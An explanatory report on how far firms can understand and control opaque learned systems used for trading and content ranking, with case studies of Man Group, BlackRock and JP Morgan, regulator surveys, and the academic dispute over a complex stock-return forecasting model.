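# Whether operators can understand opaque trading and content-ranking systems well enough to control them

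## What understanding and control mean for a learned system

A learned system is software whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers fitted to data, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. The programmer writes the procedure that searches for those numbers. Trading firms use learned systems to forecast prices and choose orders. Social media platforms use them as recommender systems, which pick and rank the posts or videos each user sees. A learned system's operator is the firm that runs it and can change or stop it.

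Operators of trading and content-ranking systems often cannot say why their system bought a particular stock or put a particular post at the top of a feed. People disagree about how much this matters for controlling the system, partly because "understanding" and "control" each have several meanings.

### Written rules and fitted numbers

Suppose a trader writes the rule "buy £400,000 of any stock that fell more than 3% yesterday". The trader chose the 3 and can give a reason for it, good or bad. A small learned model for the same job starts as a formula with blanks:

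predicted return today (%) = a × r + b × v

Here r is yesterday's return in per cent, and v is the percentage by which yesterday's trading volume exceeded its monthly average. A computer tries values for a and b on several years of past prices and keeps the pair whose predictions come closest to the actual returns. Suppose these are a = −0.10 and b = 0.002. They are the model's parameters, the fitted or chosen numbers that determine its output. The objective is the measurable quantity that the fitting increases. In this example it is the accuracy of the forecast, though a firm may tune for profit instead.

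For a stock that fell 3% on volume 50% above average, the forecast is 0.30% + 0.10% = 0.40%. If the firm buys £100,000 of stock for each 0.1% of predicted rise, it buys £400,000.

Nobody chose the coefficient of −0.10 on yesterday's return, but it is easy to interpret. In the data, stocks tended to recover a tenth of a fall the next day. A larger model, such as a neural network, may take thousands of inputs, compute many weighted sums of them, apply a simple non-linear function to each sum and pass the results to further layers of sums. The effect of yesterday's return then depends on all the other inputs, and a person can no longer say what a single parameter means.

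### The steps of a feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, groups and Pages a user follows. The system first gathers candidate posts, leaving out those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as scrolling past it or opening its link and staying on the outside site. The system combines these predictions into one relevance score and sorts the posts by it. During this process, Meta also reduces the spread of what it calls problematic content and adjusts the mix so that a user does not get several videos in a row.

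Meta's account of the scoring step doesn't include a formula. In an invented example, the score is 1 × the probability of a like, plus 10 × the probability of a comment, minus 20 × the probability that the user hides the post.

| Post | Like | Comment | Hide | Score, comment weight 10 | Score, comment weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Political post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

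The political post ranks first if the comment weight is 10, and the photo ranks first if it is 2. Large models with fitted parameters produce the probabilities. The weights are also parameters, but people set them and so decide what the feed is for.

Many of the inputs Meta lists are easy to understand, such as how often a user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. But another is "an embedding to represent the viewer", a list of fitted numbers that represents a person. Usually, nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual numbers.

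### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank. First, companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Second, many people lack the technical skill to read code. Third, the form of learned models and the scale at which they run make them opaque even to people with both access and skill.

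Secrecy can also keep operators from understanding a model if they bought it from someone else. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave, asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. A law firm summary, Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI*, reports that 46% had only a partial understanding, largely because of third-party models, and 34% a complete one. A trade press account, Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, puts the sample at 118 firms and the third-party share of AI uses at a third, up from 17% in 2022.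 The firms assessed themselves, and on AI of every kind, so the figures are weak evidence about trading models in particular. The two authorities reopened the survey in 2026 and took answers until 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

Lack of skill is also a problem within the operator. The engineers who fit a model can read its code, but the executives who answer for it and the compliance staff who approve it often cannot. Training and hiring can fix that, and a contract can require a vendor to disclose what it keeps secret. None of these helps with opacity that comes from the model's own form, which affects the engineers as much as everyone else.

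### Four levels of understanding

An operator can know a good deal about a system whose inner workings it cannot follow.

| What the operator understands | Trading model | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| The objective and the data | Fitted to ten years of daily prices to reduce forecast error | Tuned to raise predicted comments, using records of past behaviour |
| Behaviour in aggregate | Buys after falls, and so loses money in a long decline | A higher comment weight brings up more political posts |
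| One output | Bought this stock because of yesterday's 3% fall | Showed this post because the user often replies to this friend |
| The internal computation | How the inputs became the forecast, in steps a person can grasp | How the inputs became each predicted probability |

The last row requires more than a record of the arithmetic, because an engineer can log every multiplication inside a neural network without understanding the network any better. Researchers have built tools for the two lower rows, including sparse autoencoders and feature attribution. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that split a model's internal activity into parts people can try to label. Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs that produced it. It does this after the fact with a separate method, so its explanation may not match what the model computed.

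Regulators mostly use the word "explainability" for all this. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), reports that the word has no agreed definition. US agencies use it to mean how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to tracing the computation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses it to mean that people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it, which requires explaining a single output. So two firms can both call a model explainable and be claiming quite different things.

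### Three powers of control

Limiting a system means setting bounds in advance on what it can do. Operators usually do this with a hard limit, which is separate code that enforces a bound whatever the model outputs, for instance by refusing any order above £1 million. Detecting means noticing that something has gone wrong while there is still time to act. Correcting means changing what happens next, by altering a weight, refitting the model, restoring an earlier version or pressing a stop button, which trading rules call a kill function. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators give banks similar advice, which is to limit a model's use, compare its outputs with what later happened, and recalibrate or rebuild it when the two diverge. Their guidance is not binding, and they wrote it mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

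These powers vary independently of understanding. In the earlier example of the two-parameter trading model, everyone at the firm can calculate the model's output by hand, so the firm has all four levels of understanding. Suppose a data supplier sends yesterday's closing price as £1 instead of £100. The model registers a fall of 99%, forecasts a rise of 10% and orders £10 million of the stock. A minute later the staff can explain the order completely, but it has already gone out because the firm had no check on incoming prices and no cap on order size.

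If the firm uses a network that has thousands of inputs and that nobody can interpret, but applies the £1 million cap to each order, it cannot explain a single trade but still knows the most that any one order can commit. This control is real but narrow. A thousand permitted orders may still add up to a ruinous position unless the firm also caps the total, and the firm cannot use a cap on order size to detect a model that loses a little every day.

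### What a randomised test shows

In the feed example, too, an operator could reverse the order of two posts by changing one weight from 10 to 2, without knowing how the models arrived at their probabilities. The effect on two posts is easy to work out, but to learn what the new weight does across millions of users, platforms run a randomised test, randomly assigning users to different versions of the system.

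Suppose the platform randomly assigns a million users to the new weight and another million to the old one. Over a month, 1.00% of users on the old weight file a complaint, compared with 0.95% on the new one. If p is the complaint rate and n is the number of users in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about √(2p(1−p)/n), which here is 0.014 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.05 points is about three and a half times that. Because the assignment was random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the platform can conclude that the new weight reduced complaints.

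The platform cannot conclude why. The lower weight pushed down political posts, but also birthday messages, questions to neighbourhood groups and everything else that people reply to. Users may have seen fewer quarrels, or they may have found the feed duller, spent less time on it and had less to complain about. Further tests, which belong to the second level of understanding, can narrow down the cause without anyone examining the models' internals. They will miss effects that the platform does not measure or that take longer than a month to appear. They can also mislead when the groups affect each other, as when people in one group read comments written by people in the other. This problem is severe for trading firms, because two versions of a model trading in the same market change the prices each other faces.

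### Interpretable by design, or tested within limits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks tests and explanations added after a model is built are a poor substitute for a model people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she asks for models with a constrained form, such as those with very few terms or those whose forecast can only rise as a given input rises.

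Rudin's first argument is that a readable model need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a computer-fitted list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; it predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS and that it is not a learned model, so the comparison is stronger evidence against secret scores with many factors than against neural networks. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is closer to the case of learned models. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models exposed faults in the data, and fixing those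 faults brought significant gains.

Rudin's second argument is that explanations produced after the fact are unreliable. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation used alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it does not know where. It can also reproduce the model's outputs from the wrong inputs. For example, an explanation method may describe a score as based on race when it is based on age and criminal history, because both correlate with race in her data. Rudin suggests a law against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

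In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) has since offered a theory of why simple models do so well. When the inputs do not fully determine the outcomes, this noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, which leads analysts to choose simpler ones. Noise also leaves a great many models about equally accurate, and if that set is large enough, it will probably contain a simple one. She concedes that images and language are different, since a picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair, and that complex neural networks dominate there.

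On the opposing view, good evidence that a system works can justify relying on it, as doctors relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) presents a philosophical version of this view, called computational reliabilism. It holds that an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and that the reasons to trust it lie outside the algorithm, in the methods, metrics and expertise used to specify, code and maintain it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. They agree with Rudin that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, but would still let financial firms use less explainable models that perform better, given adequate safeguards. For models that set a bank's required capital, the safeguards could include a floor under the model's output or a ban on using it for some kinds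 of risk.

The weak point here is the word "reliable". *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a paper about medicine, argues that reliability can be assessed at many levels, and that a comparison between doctor and machine may come out differently at each. Similarly, a trading model may forecast well over a year but badly in the one week when the market falls sharply. Being right "most of the time" is little reassurance if the errors come together. Test results also go out of date when a system changes, and Meta says its feed models and their inputs change frequently.

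It is also unclear how far Rudin's argument extends to trading and feeds. Stock returns are extremely noisy, which on her theory should favour simple models, but an edge in accuracy too small to matter in a courtroom can be worth a lot of money over thousands of trades. Feeds rank text and video, where she accepts that complex models have an advantage. Feeds also may not count as high stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, lists online advertising as a low-stakes use. Choosing one post for one user seems similar to choosing one advertisement, but it is harder to say whether choosing all the posts for a whole country is low stakes.

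An operator could find out whether a readable model would be as accurate as its current system by fitting one to the same data and comparing the two. Rudin and her co-author complain that most people who use machine learning never try this.

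## Three finance firms whose models could not be explained

Man Group, BlackRock and JP Morgan each built machine-learning systems that they could not explain well enough to satisfy someone whose view mattered. Man Group, a London hedge fund company, held its system back for about two years before trading with it. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, never deployed its two neural networks. JP Morgan used its system on clients' currency orders from 2019 and later withdrew it. All three decisions seem to have depended on who wanted an explanation, the consequences of a mistake, and how well the models performed.

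### Man Group's long test

Around 2012, engineers at AHL, Man Group's computer-driven trading unit, built a system that found profitable patterns staff had missed. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from interviews in Bloomberg's 2017 article *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI*. The system made good returns in simulations, but the engineers could not explain why it chose its trades. Man Group usually moves its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, and his colleagues chose to test this one for longer. Ellis knew that the system would eventually lose clients some money, and he did not think large clients would accept "I can't tell you why" as an answer.

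In 2014 Nick Granger, a senior portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, let the system trade a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran. It made a profit, so he kept increasing the amount. By 2015 AI contributed roughly half the profits of the AHL Dimension Programme, one of Man's biggest funds, while controlling only a small part of the fund's assets. By 2017 Dimension managed $5.1 billion, and four Man funds with a combined $12.3 billion used AI in some way.

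Half the profits could still be a modest gain if the fund's other strategies earned little that year. Man Group declined to comment on fund performance. Bloomberg puts Dimension's total return at almost 15% over the three years to June 2017, nearly double the hedge fund average. Other funds that used AI did less well. A Eurekahedge index of 12 of them had slightly outperformed hedge funds in general since 2011 but lagged the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

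The firm also had controls. Its engineers capped the system's exposure, chose the types of asset it could trade and set parameters for volatility and trading costs. They wrote risk and compliance rules into the software. A person examined unusual trades before execution. Engineers also used what Bloomberg calls an autopsy tool to help them learn afterwards why the system had made certain decisions. Anthony Ledford, AHL's chief scientist and an AI sceptic, helped decide which new techniques the firm would adopt and put colleagues through peer reviews that they found daunting.

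Human review was practical because Man's AI systems traded slowly. The fastest traded several times a day, and others held a position for two weeks or more. A reviewer can notice that an order is ten times the usual size without knowing why the model generated it. But somebody has to define "unusual", and a long run of ordinary-looking trades based on the same mistaken pattern would get through. It is also unclear how the autopsy tool worked, and so whether its explanations matched what the model had computed. Bloomberg's list of safeguards doesn't include any rule on who could alter a live model, which was the weak point in the later case of the hedge fund Two Sigma.

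AHL's researchers could penalise an algorithm for producing strategies too similar to those that people already used, which probably made the system harder to explain. The penalty makes financial sense because a copy of an existing strategy adds little diversification, but it steers the search away from ideas that the staff would recognise.

### The August 2015 trade

Man's executives like to cite August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off a sudden fall in share prices. The system already held positions that gained from the fall. After US markets dropped about 3%, it switched to buying because prices in its data had recovered from similar falls. That day was one of its most successful. Granger said it had learned from past behaviour to look for dips to buy, and that nobody had told it to do so.

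Granger's remark partly explains the system by describing one of its trading patterns, buying after prices fall. Anyone who knows about this pattern can see that it would lose money if prices kept falling for weeks, though the exposure caps would limit the loss. The profit in August 2015 is not evidence of how the system would perform in a long decline, and the firm's own managers chose that example.

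Ellis told Bloomberg that if you know exactly what a system does and why, it is not machine learning. This is wrong as a definition, because the two-coefficient stock forecast in the previous section learned from data, and anyone can work out its predictions by hand. His remark is fairer as a description of the internal computation of large networks, but it still understates what Man Group knew, which included the data, the limits and at least some of how the system tended to behave. Ellis also said that "you have to trust the process". Man's process had included about two years of extra testing and a series of small allocations, so he had some grounds for trust.

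AHL's risk chief said in the trade publication Risk.net's *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* that overseeing learning algorithms is similar to monitoring human portfolio managers. People cannot always reliably explain why they bought something either, and firms control them with position limits and by watching their results. A model is easier to test than a person because the firm can run it on thousands of invented market conditions. But a good manager may notice that conditions are unfamiliar and stop trading, while most models will produce a forecast from whatever inputs they receive.

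### BlackRock's liquidity models

BlackRock shelved two neural networks because its quantitative staff could not explain their results to senior management, even though the networks had beaten other models in tests, according to Risk.net's *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*. Stefano Pasquali, the firm's head of liquidity research, gave this explanation at the Risk USA conference on 9 November 2018. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," he said.

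One network forecast market volume, meaning how much of an asset changes hands, and the other forecast redemption risk, the danger that many investors ask for their money back at once. A fund needs both forecasts to judge whether it can sell quickly enough to pay them. A hypothetical fund holds $200 million of a bond that trades $50 million a day, and it can sell a fifth of the daily volume without pushing the price down. It then needs 200 / (0.2 × 50) = 20 days to sell. If a model wrongly forecasts a daily volume of $100 million, the fund will plan for 10 days. The fund loses money from this error only if investors want their money within two weeks, because it then has to sell faster and accept a lower price.

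### JP Morgan's currency model

JP Morgan's model had a narrower purpose, which was to execute clients' large currency orders. Banks' execution algorithms split such orders into small pieces to limit market impact, the price movement that the order itself causes. Finadium, a finance research firm, gives the example of an algorithm that spreads a purchase over a few minutes or hours and trades aggressively near the end if it has fallen behind. In April 2019 JP Morgan launched a Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution, or DNA, which combined its existing algorithms into a single strategy. In The Trade's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms*, the bank said DNA used simulated data from various market conditions to select the order placement and execution style with the least market impact. Later that year the bank was looking to use more machine learning in currency trading.

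The bank has since phased out DNA, citing problems with data interpretation and complexity, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients, according to FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. The finance blogger mrzepczynski (2023) quoted the story on 13 November in *ML in finance needs explainability or will fail*, so the bank had withdrawn or was withdrawing the model by then. DNA therefore lasted at most about four and a half years. WatersTechnology's article of the same title has nearly the same wording, so it is not independent confirmation.

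The blogger concluded that DNA had worked and that the bank dropped it only because it was too hard to interpret. That may be right, but neither trade report gives performance figures in its account of the withdrawal. The bank may also have dropped DNA because a complicated model costs more to maintain, or because it performed no better than the old one, which would be more embarrassing to admit than that it was too complex.

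### Who wanted an explanation, and what a mistake would cost

| | Man Group | BlackRock | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Chose trades for a fund | Forecast volume and redemption risk | Chose how to carry out clients' orders |
| Who wanted reasons | Large clients, as Ellis expected | Senior management | Clients |
| Likely cost of a mistake | A loss on the money allocated to it | Forced sales in a crisis | A slightly worse price on an order |
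| Outcome | In use from 2014 | Shelved by November 2018 | Launched April 2019, withdrawn by about November 2023 |

People at Man Group predicted that clients would demand an explanation, but clients did not do so while the system was making money. They moved into the funds that relied on algorithms, and the firm's total assets rose about 77% between the start of 2014 and the 2017 article. Ellis had worried about a large loss that the firm could not explain, but nobody has reported how the same clients reacted to such a loss. At BlackRock, the people asking for an explanation would have to answer for the model's mistakes, and they could refuse to use it.

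The firms also differed in how easily they could limit a loss. Granger could start with an amount his portfolio could afford to lose. At JP Morgan, the client decided what to buy and how much, and DNA decided only how to buy it. A price one basis point (0.01 per cent) worse costs $5,000 on a $50 million order. BlackRock's networks placed no orders, so a cap on order size would not have helped. The firm could perhaps have set a minimum for their output, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for models that set a bank's capital. For example, it could have assumed that a bond fund would always need at least 15 days to sell its holdings. Pasquali does not mention in his published remarks whether BlackRock considered this.

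### When a track record can replace an explanation

A record of profits is good evidence only if it is long enough to separate skill from luck. Suppose a strategy has no skill and its yearly returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10%. Its average return over T years will typically be about 10/√T per cent away from zero, which is 5.8% after three years and 2.5% after sixteen. A strategy that really earns 5% a year therefore needs sixteen years before its average is twice what luck typically produces.

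AHL Dimension earned just under 5% a year in the three years Bloomberg reported. The standard deviation of 10% is invented, and the AI part of the fund may have been steadier, since Bloomberg says it made money gradually, in small amounts. With a standard deviation of 5%, the same test would take four years. Either way, the published record up to 2017 was too short to justify much confidence by itself, although Granger had better data than the public did.

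Evidence about an execution model can accumulate much faster. Suppose JP Morgan had randomly assigned orders to DNA or to an older algorithm, the cost of an order had a standard deviation of 20 basis points, and DNA saved half a basis point on average. With n orders in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 20 × √(2/n) basis points between the groups' average costs. For 40,000 orders in each group, that gap would be 0.14 basis points, and the saving would be about three and a half times as large.

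A client can look for the saving only in its own orders. With 200 orders in each group, chance alone produces a gap of 2 basis points between them, four times the saving, so the client cannot detect the benefit and has to trust the bank. That may be one reason clients wanted a model the bank could explain to them, even if the bank had good statistics.

BlackRock had the hardest case. If heavy redemptions come about once in ten years, a test on ten years of data includes only one, so it reveals little about how the network would handle them, even if the network does well on ordinary days. The senior managers' caution looks reasonable here. It would apply just as much to a simple model fitted to the same data, but with a simple model they can at least check whether its assumptions about a crisis are sensible.

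The three cases are also a poor sample. The accounts come from press interviews and conference remarks by the firms' own staff, and only subscribers can read the trade reports on BlackRock and JP Morgan in full. Magazines are also less likely to profile failed funds. If 100 firms each traded with an unexplained system that had no skill and an even chance of a profit in any year, about 12 would be profitable three years in a row, and a journalist who interviewed one of them would hear a story much like Man Group's.

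### How common partial understanding is

Surveys suggest that many financial firms use models they only partly understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to reported partial understanding, and 34% reported complete understanding. Those percentages are based on roughly 100 of the 118 respondents. The respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The other 31 were split between three groups, only one of which contained fund managers, so the survey included few firms like Man Group.

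Many more firms used explanation tools than completely understood their AI. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, most often a general ranking of which inputs matter or Shapley values, a form of feature attribution.

The Bank of England and the FCA published their next survey on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but most of its detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Third-party products made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances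 and contracts.

The new figures are not comparable with the 46% and 34% from 2024, because the respondents and the questions changed, and relying on technical understanding is different from having a complete understanding. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, now accounts for 56% of the reported systems, so many of the answers concern chatbots and coding assistants rather than trading systems. As in 2024, the firms assessed themselves.

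Few firms are handing trades to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also reports that autonomous trading remains limited. Trading firms have long used ordinary algorithms to place orders, so these results do not mean that firms trade by hand.

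IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 63% of whom were willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Yet 42% had no defined switch for turning off a model that crossed preset boundaries, and only 19% monitored in real time whether their models were drifting. At least 5% of respondents, and possibly as many as 42%, were therefore willing to use a black box but had no such switch. Trading rules require a stop button for algorithms that place orders, but this survey was mainly about credit and risk decisions. Its sponsors included SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software, and SAS had an interest in showing that banks need better controls.

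*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities, and 56% of them counted opaque models and a lack of explainability among the top risks of AI.

### What fund managers said in 2025 and 2026

Cliff Asness, the founder of the US fund manager AQR, once expressed reservations about machine learning in Risk.net's *AQR’s Cliff Asness*, particularly where data were limited, and described a split over it between AQR's younger and older researchers. By April 2025 machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). That was a larger commitment than Granger's first allocation. The same year, Asness told the Financial Times that AQR was "surrendering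 more to the machines". He admitted that the fund was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain.

Martin Lueck, one of AHL's founders, disagrees with this approach. In a 2026 Financial Times interview, *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he said he would not put his name or his company's reputation on positions he could not account for. He wants at least a hypothesis about why a strategy should work, which is much less than a full account of a network's computation. Granger's description of a system that buys after certain falls might come close to satisfying him, but Lueck wants the hypothesis before he invests. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*, he is happy to use machine learning to process data and test ideas, but not to let it take over the core decisions about what a portfolio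 holds. He also said that he left AHL in the 1990s partly because its model-driven trading was already a black box, about two decades before Granger gave the new system any money.

BlackRock now advertises the opposite of what Pasquali described. Chantal Giles, the firm's head of wealth for Australasia, told an investment conference in Sydney that the black box of quantitative investing "is dead", according to Capital Brief's *AI is killing the 'black box' quant fund, BlackRock's Chantal Giles says*. She said BlackRock could pick out a stock in a portfolio and give all the reasons it was there. In her view, a manager who cannot do this is not using AI properly, which is almost the reverse of Ellis's remark about machine learning.

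Giles's job is to sell BlackRock's funds, so her claim should count for little without a test. A plausible list of reasons for holding a stock may not match what the model computed. BlackRock could test the list by changing the inputs on it and seeing whether the model still selects the stock. If those inputs are the real reasons, changing them should alter the decision more than changing others would.

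## Explaining a stock-return model with thousands of inputs

BlackRock's models are private, so outsiders can't check its claim that it can give every reason for holding a stock. But they can examine a published model that forecasts the monthly return of the US stock market from as many as 12,000 inputs. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported that a strategy based on the model's forecasts would have performed well over ninety years, and finance researchers have since argued about why.

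This is an academic model that its authors tested on historical data, and no firm is known to have deployed it. Bryan Kelly also works for AQR, Cliff Asness's firm, but the paper says only that AQR may or may not use similar methods.

### From 15 predictors to 12,000 inputs

The model starts with 15 numbers for each month. Fourteen are standard predictors of stock returns, such as inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the dividend yield, and the last is the market's latest return. The model turns these into thousands of new inputs, known as random Fourier features. To make each pair of features, it draws 15 random weights, multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds the results, doubles the total, and takes the sine and cosine. Repeating this 6,000 times produces 12,000 features. These contain no new information about the month, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost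 any smooth relationship between the 15 predictors and next month's return.

The model must then find a coefficient for each feature, in the most extreme case from only 12 months of returns. With 12,000 unknowns and 12 returns to match, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Ridge regression chooses one set by penalising large coefficients. It minimises

average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

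where z is the strength of the penalty. As z approaches zero, the method picks the smallest coefficients that still fit all 12 returns exactly, which researchers call the ridgeless case. A larger z gives smaller coefficients and a looser fit. Each month the computer moves the 12-month window forward and refits the model, and the strategy invests in the market in proportion to the new forecast.

With 12,000 features and z = 1,000, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.47, meaning its average return was 0.47 times the standard deviation of its returns. Its information ratio, a similar measure for the part of the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, was 0.31. Over ninety years, this ratio is about 0.31 × √90 = 2.9 standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Over ten years, it would be only 1.0 standard error above zero, too little to rule out luck.

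A linear model that used the 15 original predictors and the same penalty did about as well, with ratios of 0.46 and 0.33. But its worst monthly loss was twice as large, and the complex strategy earned significant returns that the linear one didn't account for. The complex strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Its information ratio after 1975 was about half what it was before.

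Kelly and colleagues offered their own explanation of how a model could learn from so little data. They removed one predictor at a time and refitted the model. Without the market's latest return, the share of variation in returns that the model predicted fell by 1.9 percentage points. Removing the return on long-term bonds lowered it by 1.3 points, and removing a measure of corporate bonds' relative performance lowered it by 0.8. These three predictors vary the most within a year, so the researchers concluded that the model was exploiting short-term fluctuations.

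### The forecast as a weighted sum of past returns

Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago, whom the original paper thanks as its editor, came to a very different conclusion. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the 12-month model learns almost nothing from its predictors. He concentrates on the ridgeless case and begins with some algebra. The regression calculates its coefficients from the 12 past returns, so the forecast is itself a weighted sum of those returns:

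forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₂ is the one before it, and so on. Each w is the weight on the corresponding return. The weights depend on how closely the current predictors resemble those just before each past return.

With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

s = exp(−2d²)

where d² is the sum of the squared differences between their 15 predictors. Two identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different months have a similarity near 0. A computer could therefore skip the 12,000 features and work out almost the same forecast from the 15 predictors.

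The weights come from

w = K⁻¹s

where s is now the list of similarities between the present and each past month, and K is a table of the past months' similarities to one another. Multiplying by the inverse of K stops the formula from counting two nearly identical past months as two separate pieces of evidence. If the regression has a ridge penalty, it adds a positive number to each diagonal entry of K, which generally shrinks the weights.

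An invented example with three past months shows the calculation. Their similarities to the present are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, starting with the most recent. Neighbouring past months have a similarity of 0.50 to each other, and the first and third have a similarity of 0.40. The weights must satisfy three equations:

w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.50

0.5w₁ + w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.40

0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃ = 0.35

The solution is w₁ = 0.375, w₂ = 0.150 and w₃ = 0.125. If the market returned 2%, −1% and 4% in those months, the forecast is 0.375 × 2% − 0.150 × 1% + 0.125 × 4% = 1.10%.

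The returns do not appear in the three equations. Whatever the market did in those months, the weights would be the same.

The real model is slightly more complicated because Kelly and colleagues rescale the features within each window. Nagel reproduced the effect by adding 0.69 times the average similarity to every entry in s. Forecasts from the adjusted formula had a correlation of 0.93 with the original model's forecasts.

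### Why it resembles momentum scaled by volatility

Many of the 15 predictors change slowly. The dividend yield, for instance, is usually closer to its value last month than to its value ten months ago. Recent months therefore tend to be the most similar to the present, so their returns get the largest weights. A strategy based on these weights tends to buy after recent rises, which makes it a momentum strategy.

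The weights are smaller when the predictors have been more volatile, because the distances are larger. Doubling every squared distance in the example squares every similarity, so 0.50 becomes 0.25. The weights fall to 0.217, 0.089 and 0.065, and the forecast falls from 1.10% to 0.61%, even though the past returns are unchanged. The strategy therefore takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel thinks this explains why it seems to anticipate recessions, since the predictors are typically calm outside recessions.

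To test this account, Nagel wrote a rule that involves no fitting. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the ridgeless model. When he controlled for the market and this rule, about two-thirds of the model's unexplained return disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

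A model could also have learned from the data that momentum is profitable. To test this, Nagel altered the market returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model kept buying after gains, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. That loss is only borderline significant, but a model that had learned the reversals should have profited from them.

Using the real returns again, he then randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroyed much of the predictors' information about future returns but preserved their persistence and volatility. The information ratio barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.23.

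The test in which Kelly and colleagues removed predictors shows which ones the model depends on, but these results suggest that the reason may have nothing to do with forecasting. The predictors that vary most also contribute most to d², so removing one of them changes the similarities, and therefore the strategy's positions, even if that predictor contains no information about future returns.

Nagel also calculated the best performance such a model could achieve. In a simulated market like the one in the original paper, where returns depend on 12,000 features, a model fitted to 12 months of data would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even if returns contained no random noise, the ratio would reach only 0.10, because 12 observations can reveal at most 12 combinations of the coefficients. He doesn't reject complex models in general. With several decades of data, the same method could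 search for periods in the distant past that resembled the present and learn from what followed them.

### The authors' reply and later tests

Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the recent criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, which can be much lower because the penalty shrinks the coefficients. The original paper had also found that the model earned significant returns beyond those of an ordinary 12-month momentum strategy, but that comparison did not include the scaling by predictor volatility that Nagel's argument depends on.

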